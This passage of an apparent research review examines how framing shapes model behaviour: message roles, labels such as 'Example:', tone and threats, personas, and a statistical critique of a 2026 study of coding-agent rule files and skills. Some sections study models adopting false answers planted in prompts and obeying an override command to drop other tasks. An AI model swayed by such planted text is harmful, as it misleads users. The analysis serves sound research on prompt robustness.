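To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy under the same label, either in a real system message or as text in a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the policy less often in the system message in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This drop may not be due to the role, because moving the policy also changed its position relative to the tool descriptions, which the software puts in the system message. In formatting tasks, which needed no tools, the drop didn't appear in any combination. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time in the real role and 54–63% of the time under the label alone.

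Neither order, seat nor label resolves these conflicts in every model. The researchers tried to use the results for pairs of instructions to predict the outcomes of conflicts among three or five. Knowing whether an instruction came before or after the task improved the predictions in all 26 combinations. Knowing the seat improved them in 10 of 14 combinations for Qwen 3.5 and both for gpt-oss, but only 3 of 10 for Qwen 3. When models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they mentioned the conflict in at most 3% of replies.

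These results show that the order of instructions, which is part of format, can strongly affect which one a model follows, though the model must still respond to an instruction's content to follow it.

### One sentence under different labels

*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2026) measures the influence of labels such as "Reference:" and "Example:". The researchers took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, and added a sentence to the prompt such as "The answer is (B)" with the text of an incorrect option. The sentence stayed the same while its label changed. The last three columns show how often each model gave the wrong answer in its prompt.

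| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

With GPT-5.5, "Reference:" produced 80.2% and "Evidence:" 71.6%, about the same as no label. The effect also appeared in the probabilities that Qwen2.5 7B gave the options before it answered. Based on the average log-probability gap, the wrong option was about 10,000 times as probable as the right one after "Instruction:" and about 1/300 as probable after "Example:".

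"Instruction: The answer is (B)" can reasonably mean "answer B", so some of the highest scores may reflect obedience more than trust in a false claim. The label "Example:" suggests that the sentence is a sample of what an answer looks like, not a claim about this question. All four models treated that label roughly as a person who understood the word would.

Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by putting one label inside another. In this run, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 82.6% of the time after "Reference:", but only 28.2% of the time when an "Example:" label enclosed the reference. The rate for an instruction inside an example was 5.8%. If "Reference" and "Instruction" were simple trigger words, they should have kept most of their effect inside the example.

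The invented label "Zorple:" raised Llama 3 8B's adoption rate from 73.4% to 88.4%, slightly above the rate with "Instruction:". This suggests a different explanation for this older model, since an unfamiliar word with a colon was enough to make the sentence more influential. However, "Example:" still reduced the sentence's influence sharply.

The effect of a label also depended on what else the model could use. On arithmetic problems that GPT-5.5 could work out itself, it never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading earlier solution. When the false claim appeared inside a short passage, the model adopted it 39.4% of the time with the label "Reference:" and 23.2% with "Example:", a much smaller gap than for the bare sentence. When the options had no letters and the model had to answer in a short phrase, the rates were 76.0% and 5.2%, so the effect doesn't depend on copying a letter.

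### Whether framing is separate from content

These labels are framing because they leave the question unchanged, but they are also content because they contain information a competent reader would pick up. "Example:" marks the next sentence as an illustration, and "this is urgent" means that a delay would cause harm. A human assistant who has two incompatible jobs and does the urgent one has understood the message and acted sensibly. When a model makes the same choice, its sensitivity to framing is evidence that it uses the meaning of the text.

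Some influence prefixes come even closer to ordinary instructions. One override command, "Make this the sole focus right now", leaves the wording of the directive unchanged but tells the model to drop the other task, which is a constraint on what to do. A comparison of framing with content that counted the command's whole effect as framing would attribute to framing an effect that came from content.

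The distinction is still useful because an experimenter can hold the task fixed while varying what someone says about it. But a large framing effect supports context priming only if the cue's meaning is irrelevant to the effect. Nonsense text of the same length tests this directly, as do combinations such as a reference inside an example, where the same words should have a different effect if the model processes their combined meaning. In these tests, meaning explains most of the direction of the effects, but the Qwen models' response to nonsense Latin and Llama's response to "Zorple:" are real effects of the text being present, regardless of its meaning.

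A response that depends on meaning can still be undesirable. Reciprocity was the most effective strategy, although someone's past patience is a weak reason to argue that remote work reduces productivity. People also give in to such appeals even when they fully understand them, and a developer may reasonably want a model that resists them.

### Politeness, threats and payment on factual questions

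Tone gives a model even less reason to change its answer to a factual question, since a rude question about chemistry has the same answer as a polite one. A difference in accuracy between polite and rude prompts is therefore hard to explain as a sensible response to what the tone means.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. This gap amounts to two questions, as the test had only 50. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper with the same title, tested seven tones on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ran each version ten times. They found no advantage for rudeness over politeness on GPT-4o. The table shows five of the tones.

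| Model | No prefix | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 10, so tone can substantially affect small models' performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher with every added tone than with none, possibly because any short introduction helps. The experiment can't test this because its neutral condition had no added text. For three of the models, the significance tests compare repeated runs on the same questions, so they show that the differences are repeatable on those questions, but not that they would hold for other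 questions or other threats. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile prompts may send models into different modes of reasoning, but they call this explanation speculative.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on some humanities questions but had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Politeness can affect accuracy much more on a single question than on a whole test. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of Wharton's Prompting Science reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on very difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times per prompt. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 60 points on some questions, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. As with Sadrieh's templates,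 the effect depends on the question, so seeing politeness help on one question gives a user little reason to expect it to help on another.

Emotional remarks have similarly weak average effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions, such as happiness or anger, before questions from six benchmarks. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 mostly stayed close to their accuracy without the sentence. It varied more on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings might be relevant. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on medical questions. A small program that learned to pick an emotion for each question gave more reliable gains than any fixed emotion, which also suggests that the effects depend on the question.

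Promising models payment for correct answers had no detectable effect in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), and neither did asking them to behave like a human participant. The paper tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models already averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks, so they could improve little there, but they averaged only 25–37% on three others, where they had plenty of room to improve.

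Tone seems to matter more when people or software rate the quality of open-ended writing. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) found in *No Universal Courtesy* that polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, though the effect varied between languages and models. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), ChatGPT improved its answers more when people told it to take pride in them, while telling it to be ashamed made no significant difference. Telling it to take pride in its answers may also imply a request for a more thorough revision, so this could again be an effect of content.

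### Expert personas

An expert persona, such as "You are an expert in biology", names a subject and a level of skill but supplies no biology. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such personas on 27 factual and reasoning tasks with nine Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, all released in 2024 and now superseded. The persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

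Irrelevant persona details often lowered accuracy, by up to almost 30 points when a model was given a name or a favourite colour. That figure is for the worst of 12 names or six colours on a task, so, like the spread between layouts, it overstates the effect of a typical choice. More relevant expertise helped slightly on average. Each step from an unrelated field towards the right one added about 0.2 points, and each step from a broad specialism to a narrower one added about 0.8. The models were therefore responding to the persona's content, but the benefit was too small to matter for most purposes.

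Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report a less favourable result for factual questions in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested six open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, including two trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Personas helped when the score depended on how the model behaved. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, and the long version helped more than the short one. A persona can specify the behaviour a safety test measures, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

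The results for the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output most resemble context priming. Every persona improved these models' ratings for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert helped barely more than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional context, which may activate the long reasoning that these models learned in training. But all the texts they compared gave the model a role, so the improvement could have come from the role or from the extra text alone.

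## The 2026 study of coding-agent rule files that proposed context priming

Context priming, the idea that rules help mainly by being present, comes from experiments on long programming tasks. For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, posted in April 2026 and revised in May, Zhang and colleagues collected 679 instruction files containing 25,532 rules from the code-sharing site GitHub. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded, more than 5,000 times with different sets of rules. The paper's data support context priming much less strongly than its headline result suggests, and they leave open whether the rules helped at all.

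### Eight conditions on 58 tasks

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. Zhang and colleagues chose 58 tasks that the agent had solved one or two times out of three without rules, because it is harder to tell whether rules help on tasks that the agent always or never solves.

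The table shows the results of the first experiment. "Gained" tasks are those the agent solved only with the rules, and "lost" tasks are those it solved only without them.

| Rules | Solved | Gained | Lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random files | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated by experts | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| From a mismatched domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
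| From a matching domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| In shuffled order | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| In unconverted format | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks where two conditions had the same result. In the comparison for random files, the results differed on 16 tasks and split 12 to 4. Sixteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 7.7% of the time, so the p-value is 0.077. None of the seven comparisons has a p-value below the usual 5% threshold.

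Zhang and colleagues base the priming hypothesis on the similar gains from random, shuffled, mismatched and unconverted rules, which are hard to explain if the gains depend on particular content. If the random files serve as the placebo, the effect of having a rule file is 13.8 points and the effect of its content is zero.

But these conditions don't remove enough content to support the argument. Shuffled files still contain every rule, and random or mismatched files can contain some of the same good general advice as the curated ones. The experiment did not test off-topic text, nonsense or a single vague sentence.

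### One no-rule score for seven comparisons

The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50 and measured the no-rule score again, this time getting 60.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe this score as an average over three runs, while the earlier 50.0% came from a single run. Random and curated rules score 3.5 points above 60.3%, popular rules match it, and the other four conditions score 1.7 to 3.4 points below it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two no-rule scores to random variation between runs. They also report that scores stayed stable from 0 to 50 rules. But if the mere presence of rules made the agent more careful, its score should have risen once rules were added.

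A rough calculation shows how much variation to expect. Suppose the agent really has a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of solving each task. The number solved in one run then has this standard deviation:

√(58 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 3.6 tasks, or 6.2 points

The difference between two runs under identical conditions has a standard deviation of about 5.1 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points. The best rule conditions gained eight tasks, or about 1.6 standard deviations. We would also expect two identical runs to disagree on about 26 of the 58 tasks. Runs with rules differed from the no-rule run on 16 to 30 tasks, with an average of 22. Adding a rule file therefore changed no more results than we would expect from running the agent again.

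For its main statistical claim, the paper relies on a sign test, which counts how many comparisons go in the same direction. All seven rule conditions beat the no-rule condition. If these were seven independent coin tosses, the probability would be:

(1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.008

The seven comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same no-rule run. If that run scored low by chance, every set of rules would look helpful. If rules had no effect, each of the eight conditions would be equally likely to come last, so the no-rule condition would come last about one time in eight.

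In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% of them with a set of 18 rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% in five measurements without rules. Concluding from these results that rules do harm would be just as weak, because all five comparisons use the same score for the full set of rules. The same reasoning would ignore this and give a probability of (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03 for five results in the same direction.

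Cochran's Q test of all eight original conditions together, including the one with no rules, shows no significant difference among them (p = 0.697). The case for priming assumes that random and curated rules are equally good because they tied, but also that the advantage over no rules is real, although it was not significant in any single comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests can detect paired differences of about 15 points, so the experiment might well miss an advantage of curated over random rules that was nearly as large as the whole reported gain.

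The headline gain of 14 points also describes only the two best conditions. The paper's discussion of limitations calls it the average gain, but the average over all seven conditions is 9.6 points.

### Eight tasks out of 500

The choice of tasks makes the effect look larger than it would on the whole benchmark. Eight more solved tasks are 13.8% of the 58 selected but only 1.6% of all 500. Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks the agent always or never solved had the same results under all conditions, so 1.6 percentage points is a reasonable estimate for the whole benchmark. Their selection greatly reduces the computing needed, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it magnifies the gain and the random variation by the same factor.

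In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured that variation on all 500 tasks by running 12 setups ten times each with Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted even when the models always chose the most probable token, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token is chosen. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then led to different solutions.

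Claude Opus 4.6 may vary less than these models, but the comparison roughly indicates how many runs a convincing test would need. According to the calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. By the same scaling, a gain of 1.6 points would take about 14.

### Prohibitions and positive directives

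Zhang and colleagues also asked which rules help. They wrote 18 rules and removed them one at a time from the full set, again on 35 tasks. If the agent solved fewer tasks without a rule, they counted that rule as helpful. The table shows the seven rules whose removal changed the score by more than 5 points.

| Rule | Estimated effect of including it | p |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor (restructure) unrelated code | +20.0 points | 0.016 |
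| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 points | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 points | 0.508 |
| Handle edge cases | −11.4 points | 0.289 |
| Read existing test files | −14.3 points | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 points | 0.180 |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones are positive directives. The paper therefore advises developers to tell agents what not to do. A split this clean would occur by chance one time in 35, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.029.

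That value depends on how large an effect the researchers required to count a rule as helpful or harmful. One task is worth 2.9 points, so the rule about unrelated files counts as helpful because of two tasks. With a threshold of 7 points, that rule drops out and p rises to 0.067. With a threshold of 10 points, only one helpful and three harmful rules remain, and p is 0.25. A test that uses the sizes of the effects without a threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues report all these figures and call the pattern suggestive.

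The result also depends on how they classified one rule. "Preserve backward compatibility" is worded as a directive, but following it means not breaking programs that rely on the existing code. If it counts as a prohibition, the split is no longer perfect and the p-value is about 0.14, even with the original threshold. The remaining two prohibitions, which concern unrequested documentation and the project's build settings, each had an estimated effect of −2.9 points.

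Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself. Its p-value matches a result in which removing the rule made the agent fail seven tasks it had passed and pass none it had failed. But with 18 rules tested, the chance of at least one result this extreme in either direction by luck is roughly one in four, and the paper acknowledges that the result would not survive a strict correction for multiple tests. A rule to make minimal, targeted changes, which requires much the same behaviour, had an estimated effect of only +2.9 points.

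Other parts of the study don't show a clear advantage for prohibitions either. The third experiment gave the agent ten rules of a single type, or a mixture, on the 58 tasks:

| Type of rule | Solved |
|---|---|
| Tools and process | 63.8% |
| Mixed | 62.1% |
| Safety | 60.3% |
| Code style | 56.9% |
| Architecture | 53.4% |

The safety rules, which the paper classes as constraints, came third. The differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.549).

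Another test gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it normally solved. The agent failed at least two tasks with 14 of the 18 rules, and it failed four with three of the rules. One of those three was the rule against new dependencies, which had looked helpful before. But when Zhang and colleagues reran the tasks without any rule, the agent failed 11.8% of them. At that rate, chance alone would lead the agent to fail at least two tasks with about 11 of the 18 rules and at least four tasks with two or three of the rules, which is close to the observed result.

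Choosing tasks because the agent solved them also biases this kind of test, since such tasks can only stay solved or get worse. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) show that selecting cases by a noisy score and then reusing that score can be misleading. They analysed 7,554 runs of coding agents with and without skills. A strategy that loaded a skill only when the agent's score without it was low appeared to improve results. When they randomly shuffled the labels marking which runs had used a skill, which removes any real effect, the strategy still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points.

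Zhang and colleagues found that the 18 rules together did much less harm than the tests of single rules implied. They suggest that the distortions from different rules partly cancel out, while the priming effect remains. A simpler explanation is that most of the harm attributed to single rules was random variation, so there was little real harm to add up when the rules were combined.

### The analogy with reward shaping

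To explain why prohibitions might work better, Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A designer can add extra rewards for progress, but a badly chosen bonus may teach the wrong behaviour. A robot that earns points for approaching a goal might learn to walk back and forth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward avoids this problem:

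F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, Φ gives each situation a value called its potential, and γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the potentials in the extra rewards cancel, except those at the start and end. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(start) whatever the program does, so the best strategy stays the same.

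In the analogy, a prohibition resembles this harmless kind of reward because it matters only when the agent is about to make a mistake. A directive such as "read test files" adds an activity whether or not the task needs it, like a bonus that pulls the agent away from its real goal.

The analogy did poorly when the researchers tested its predictions. Rules about tools and process, which they class as dependent on the situation, did score higher than general rules about style and architecture, but not significantly. There was no abrupt change in the score as rules accumulated. The effects of two rules were also supposed to add up:

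expected score with A and B = score with A + score with B − score with neither

For three of the five pairs, the result was within 10 points of this prediction. For another pair, the prediction was 48.6% and the agent scored 71.4%. Because each prediction combines the random variation of three scores, an error of this size is not strong evidence that the rules interact.

Another, more basic problem with the reward-shaping analogy is that a rule in a prompt provides no reward, and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't learn from one task to the next in these experiments. The theorem is about which strategy is best and doesn't explain why a prohibition should help an agent solve more tasks. Zhang and colleagues call reward shaping "a generative metaphor rather than a theory", which seems right.

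### "Do not" is part of the content

The paper's two main findings are hard to reconcile. A rule to refactor code and a rule not to refactor it differ in content. If prohibitions help and directives hurt, content matters, and an agent with the right rules should do better than one with random rules. The advice to developers has the same problem, since it combines a recommendation to choose prohibitions with the claim that "presence beats phrasing".

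The rule against refactoring has an estimated effect of 20 points, larger than the 13.8 points attributed to the presence of a whole file. This weighs against the possible reply that content matters a little and presence matters more. Zhang and colleagues also call polarity, the choice between "do" and "do not", a structural property of rules. But their prohibitions mostly limit how much code the agent may change, while their directives mostly concern style and ways of working. The experiment therefore can't separate a rule's polarity from its subject, which would require stating the same requirement in both forms. Limiting changes is also especially likely to help on SWE-bench, where a small repair is usually enough. The paper acknowledges that tasks that reward broader changes might not favour these rules.

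In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of a single requirement. They added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a particular comment in every Python function it added or changed. The version worded as a prohibition read "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment", followed by the comment and its position. The table shows how often every relevant function in a session had the comment.

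| Model | Direct instruction | With a reason | "If you…" | "Never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The prohibition did worse than the direct instruction in all four models, though the difference was significant only for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't refute the polarity finding, because it measures compliance, not task success. The prohibition is also awkwardly worded, because it demands an action, while Zhang and colleagues' prohibitions forbid one. Each style was tested with only one sentence, so the effect may come from the wording of those sentences rather than the style. But the result is evidence against a general rule that models respond better to "never" than to "always".

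Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested more wordings on a simpler requirement, an answer with an exact number of words. Across 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with an instruction to avoid any other number of words. But the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive form.

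The researchers then gave nine of the models a positive instruction with the number at the end of the sentence, and compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7%. The instruction to avoid other lengths scored 33.8% in the same test, so much of its disadvantage could come from its sentence structure rather than its negative wording. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", perhaps because a prohibition evokes the habit it has to suppress.

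Yang and Fan's experiments provide some evidence that prohibitions help through their content. Few of the skills they tested helped, and warnings about bad practices were the most reliably useful part of those that did.

### The search for a replication

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with the same conditions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites the findings that random rules did as well as curated ones and that prohibitions worked, but tests neither. Zhang and colleagues mention one outside result in favour of rules. The company Arize AI reported an improvement of more than 15% with a different agent, but didn't compare good rules with random ones.

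Related experiments have mostly failed to find a gain from adding instruction files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 real programming tasks, with different ways of supplying such files. In 288 runs, the way the files were supplied made no measurable difference to how often the agents' code was correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* had also found no significant improvement in task success. These results are consistent with the finding that different kinds of rules perform about equally well, but they cast doubt on the benefit of having rules at all, which priming is supposed to explain.

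Rules can make a large difference when they tell the agent something it couldn't otherwise know. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) built a small project with its own conventions, such as reading the current time only through the project's clock module. A program, also called Cortex, wrote rules and skills from a developer's corrections and kept those that helped in repeated tests. On new tasks involving the conventions, these rules and skills raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 55 points compared with using none. On ordinary bugs, which involved no conventions, the pass rate fell by 0.8 points.

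Giampieri's main comparison doesn't measure a presence effect, because no placebo reached the agent and most of the rules loaded only when the agent opened certain files. But the agent could hardly have learned about the clock module from general encouragement to work carefully, so most of the gain must come from content. Two measurements with identical instruction files also differed by 3.3 points.

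The benefit of such rules depends on the model. The rules and skills from one of Giampieri's runs added 66.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 5.6 for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the conventions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found something similar in a small personal project, using five tasks on which an agent had once made a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times with the fix that the mistake had prompted and three times without it. The model finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the mistake did not recur even without the fix.

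Zhang and colleagues predict a similar decline for rules about how to write code, because new models increasingly learn these habits in training. They expect rules to stay useful for an organisation's own priorities and prohibitions, which a model can't learn in training. This is plausible, but it implies that rules matter for their content.

The paper covers one model, one agent and one set of Python repairs, and Zhang and colleagues say the most important next step is to test other agents and kinds of task. They also propose a sharper test of priming that compares full rule files with a minimal prime, such as the sentence "follow best practices". If the sentence helped as much as a file, the file's details would be adding little on those tasks. The sentence also has some content, so the test would need irrelevant text as well to show whether the advice matters at all. It would also need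 many more runs. Under the assumptions above, running the 58 tasks about 12 times in each condition would narrow the 95% confidence interval for a difference to ±5 points on those tasks.

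## Comparing instructions with placebo text of the same length

Several studies from 2026 included a control with irrelevant text, which the rule-file experiment lacked. Most tested skills, and the rest tested error messages and reminders of an agent's role. In the skill studies, placebo text left task success about the same or made it slightly worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that structured text helps regardless of its content.

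### Why skill benchmarks disagreed

Early benchmarks of skills gave conflicting results. In SkillsBench, which covers tasks from many fields, skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points. In SWE-Skills-Bench, which uses programming problems in the style of SWE-bench, 39 of 49 skills brought no improvement. Yang and Fan point out that neither benchmark included an irrelevant skill of the same length, so neither could separate the effect of a skill's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

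The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Training data includes a great deal of ordinary programming, so a skill probably adds less there than in a specialised field. Who writes the skill also matters. The 16.2-point gain came from skills curated by people, while skills written by language models brought no overall benefit on the same benchmark, as Huang (2026) notes in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*.

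Two relevant skills can also differ in usefulness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared groups of alternative skills for the same task. In 16 of 69 groups, the skill ranked most relevant did worse than at least one ranked below it, though some of these reversals could be chance. A Qwen model in the coding agent OpenCode solved 14.5% of the tasks with the top-ranked skills and 20.3% with skills the researchers chose because they supported the operations each task required. Its result with no skill fell between the two. A benchmark's average therefore depends partly on which skills its makers picked.

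### Irrelevant skills in web development

Yang and Fan tested 31 public skills on 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and automated browser tests check the result. The two researchers judged all 1,550 combinations of skill and project and found 117 in which the skill covered the project's main technology. They then compared four conditions:

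- no skill
- the matching skill
- an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length
- the matching skill with one part removed, for a few of the combinations

The researchers put only a skill's main text into the prompt and left its other files in the agent's workspace to keep the lengths comparable. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on the share of tasks solved within two attempts.

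| Model | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The matching skill lowered the average score of every model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, an irrelevant skill caused most or all of the drop, and both of these presence effects were statistically significant. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, an irrelevant skill made almost no difference, and Yang and Fan conclude that the content of the matching skill misled the models. This conclusion is less secure because these content effects are little more than a point, while Claude Sonnet 4's overall score without a skill varied by 4.4 points across three runs.

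None of the four models benefited from the mere presence of a skill. All 31 skills concern web development, so even an irrelevant one is structured text on the general topic, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues expected to activate priming. Priming might require rules about how to work rather than guides to a particular technology, but then the effect would depend on what the text says.

The matching skills lowered scores most reliably on easy tasks, with losses from 4.0 points for GPT-5.1 to 10.7 for Qwen3-Coder. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to add a form headed "Create Blog". Its first version also had a button with those words, and the test failed because it found the text in two places. Without a skill, the model renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill that advised naming buttons after the action they perform, it chose "Create Blog Post", which still contained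 the heading's words, and failed again.

In another project, the content helped. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the tasks without a skill or with the placebo, because it kept producing an empty box that the test counted as invisible. It solved 18% with the matching skill, which contained advice to give page elements both text and an explicit visibility setting. Large effects in opposite directions can therefore produce a small average.

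It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Yang and Fan report that between 60% and 95% of the combinations that improved with the matching skill also did better with it than with the placebo. However, they selected these combinations because the matching skill had scored well, and a score that was high by chance would look good in either comparison. Zhang and Long demonstrated the same kind of selection bias. Yang and Fan also found that a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. Models may differ in which skills they need, but random variation in the scores would also weaken the correlations.

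Yang and Fan tested which parts of a skill help by removing one part at a time in five combinations where the whole skill had helped at least two models. The whole skill raised the score by 5.1 points on average. Removing its warnings about bad practices lowered the score by 3.1 points, removing its positive rules did not lower it, and removing its example code raised it by 0.7 points.

Only the warnings had a significant effect when the researchers compared individual tasks (p = 0.008). That test treats the tasks as independent, although a failure early in a project can prevent success later. When they averaged the results within each combination of model and project, the 95% interval for the warnings ran from −3.3 to +9.8 points. The example code improved DeepSeek's results by 8.3 points and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's by 15.3 points.

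### Data science and office supplies

Huang used a placebo much further from the topic. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work, and Huang used them unedited. The placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies, with the same kind of headings as the real skill and a length within 1% of it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Huang tested two of them both with and without extended reasoning. They answered each of 56 tasks in a single reply, without running code.

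The models solved 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 66.9% with the office-supply guide and 67.5% with the real skill. The presence effect was therefore −1.4 points (95% interval −3.4 to +0.6) and the content effect +0.6 points (−2.2 to +3.4). Neither text improved on having no skill, so the similar results for the real and irrelevant text are not evidence that skills work through context priming.

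| Type of work | No skill | Placebo | Real skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports in JSON | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Writing database queries | 88.9% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| Cleaning data | 57.1% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 27.8% | 28.6% |

Many tasks were too easy or too hard to reveal a benefit. Without a skill, only 17 of the 56 tasks had a success rate between 30% and 80%. Huang also did not test an expert-written skill, so we don't know whether a better skill would have raised the scores.

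Some failures on the data-cleaning tasks clearly came from the content of the skill. One task asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. A model that had passed the task without these notes followed them when they were included, and failed. If the model had treated the skill only as a cue to work carefully, it would have had no reason to make these particular changes.

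Huang then added a sentence telling the models to follow the task when it conflicted with the skill. This fixed 12 of the 23 cases where the real skill had turned a success into a failure. But it also caused eight new failures and lost four successes that only the real skill had produced, so the overall score rose only to 68.7%.

### Skills that supply missing knowledge

A skill can help much more when it contains something the model doesn't know. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 216,938 skills and tested when they help. For ordinary programming and data-processing tasks, the researchers added either three skills found by keyword search or three fixed, irrelevant skills of similar length. They also wrote tasks that depend on invented conventions explained in only one accompanying skill, such as an arbitrary way of computing a checksum.

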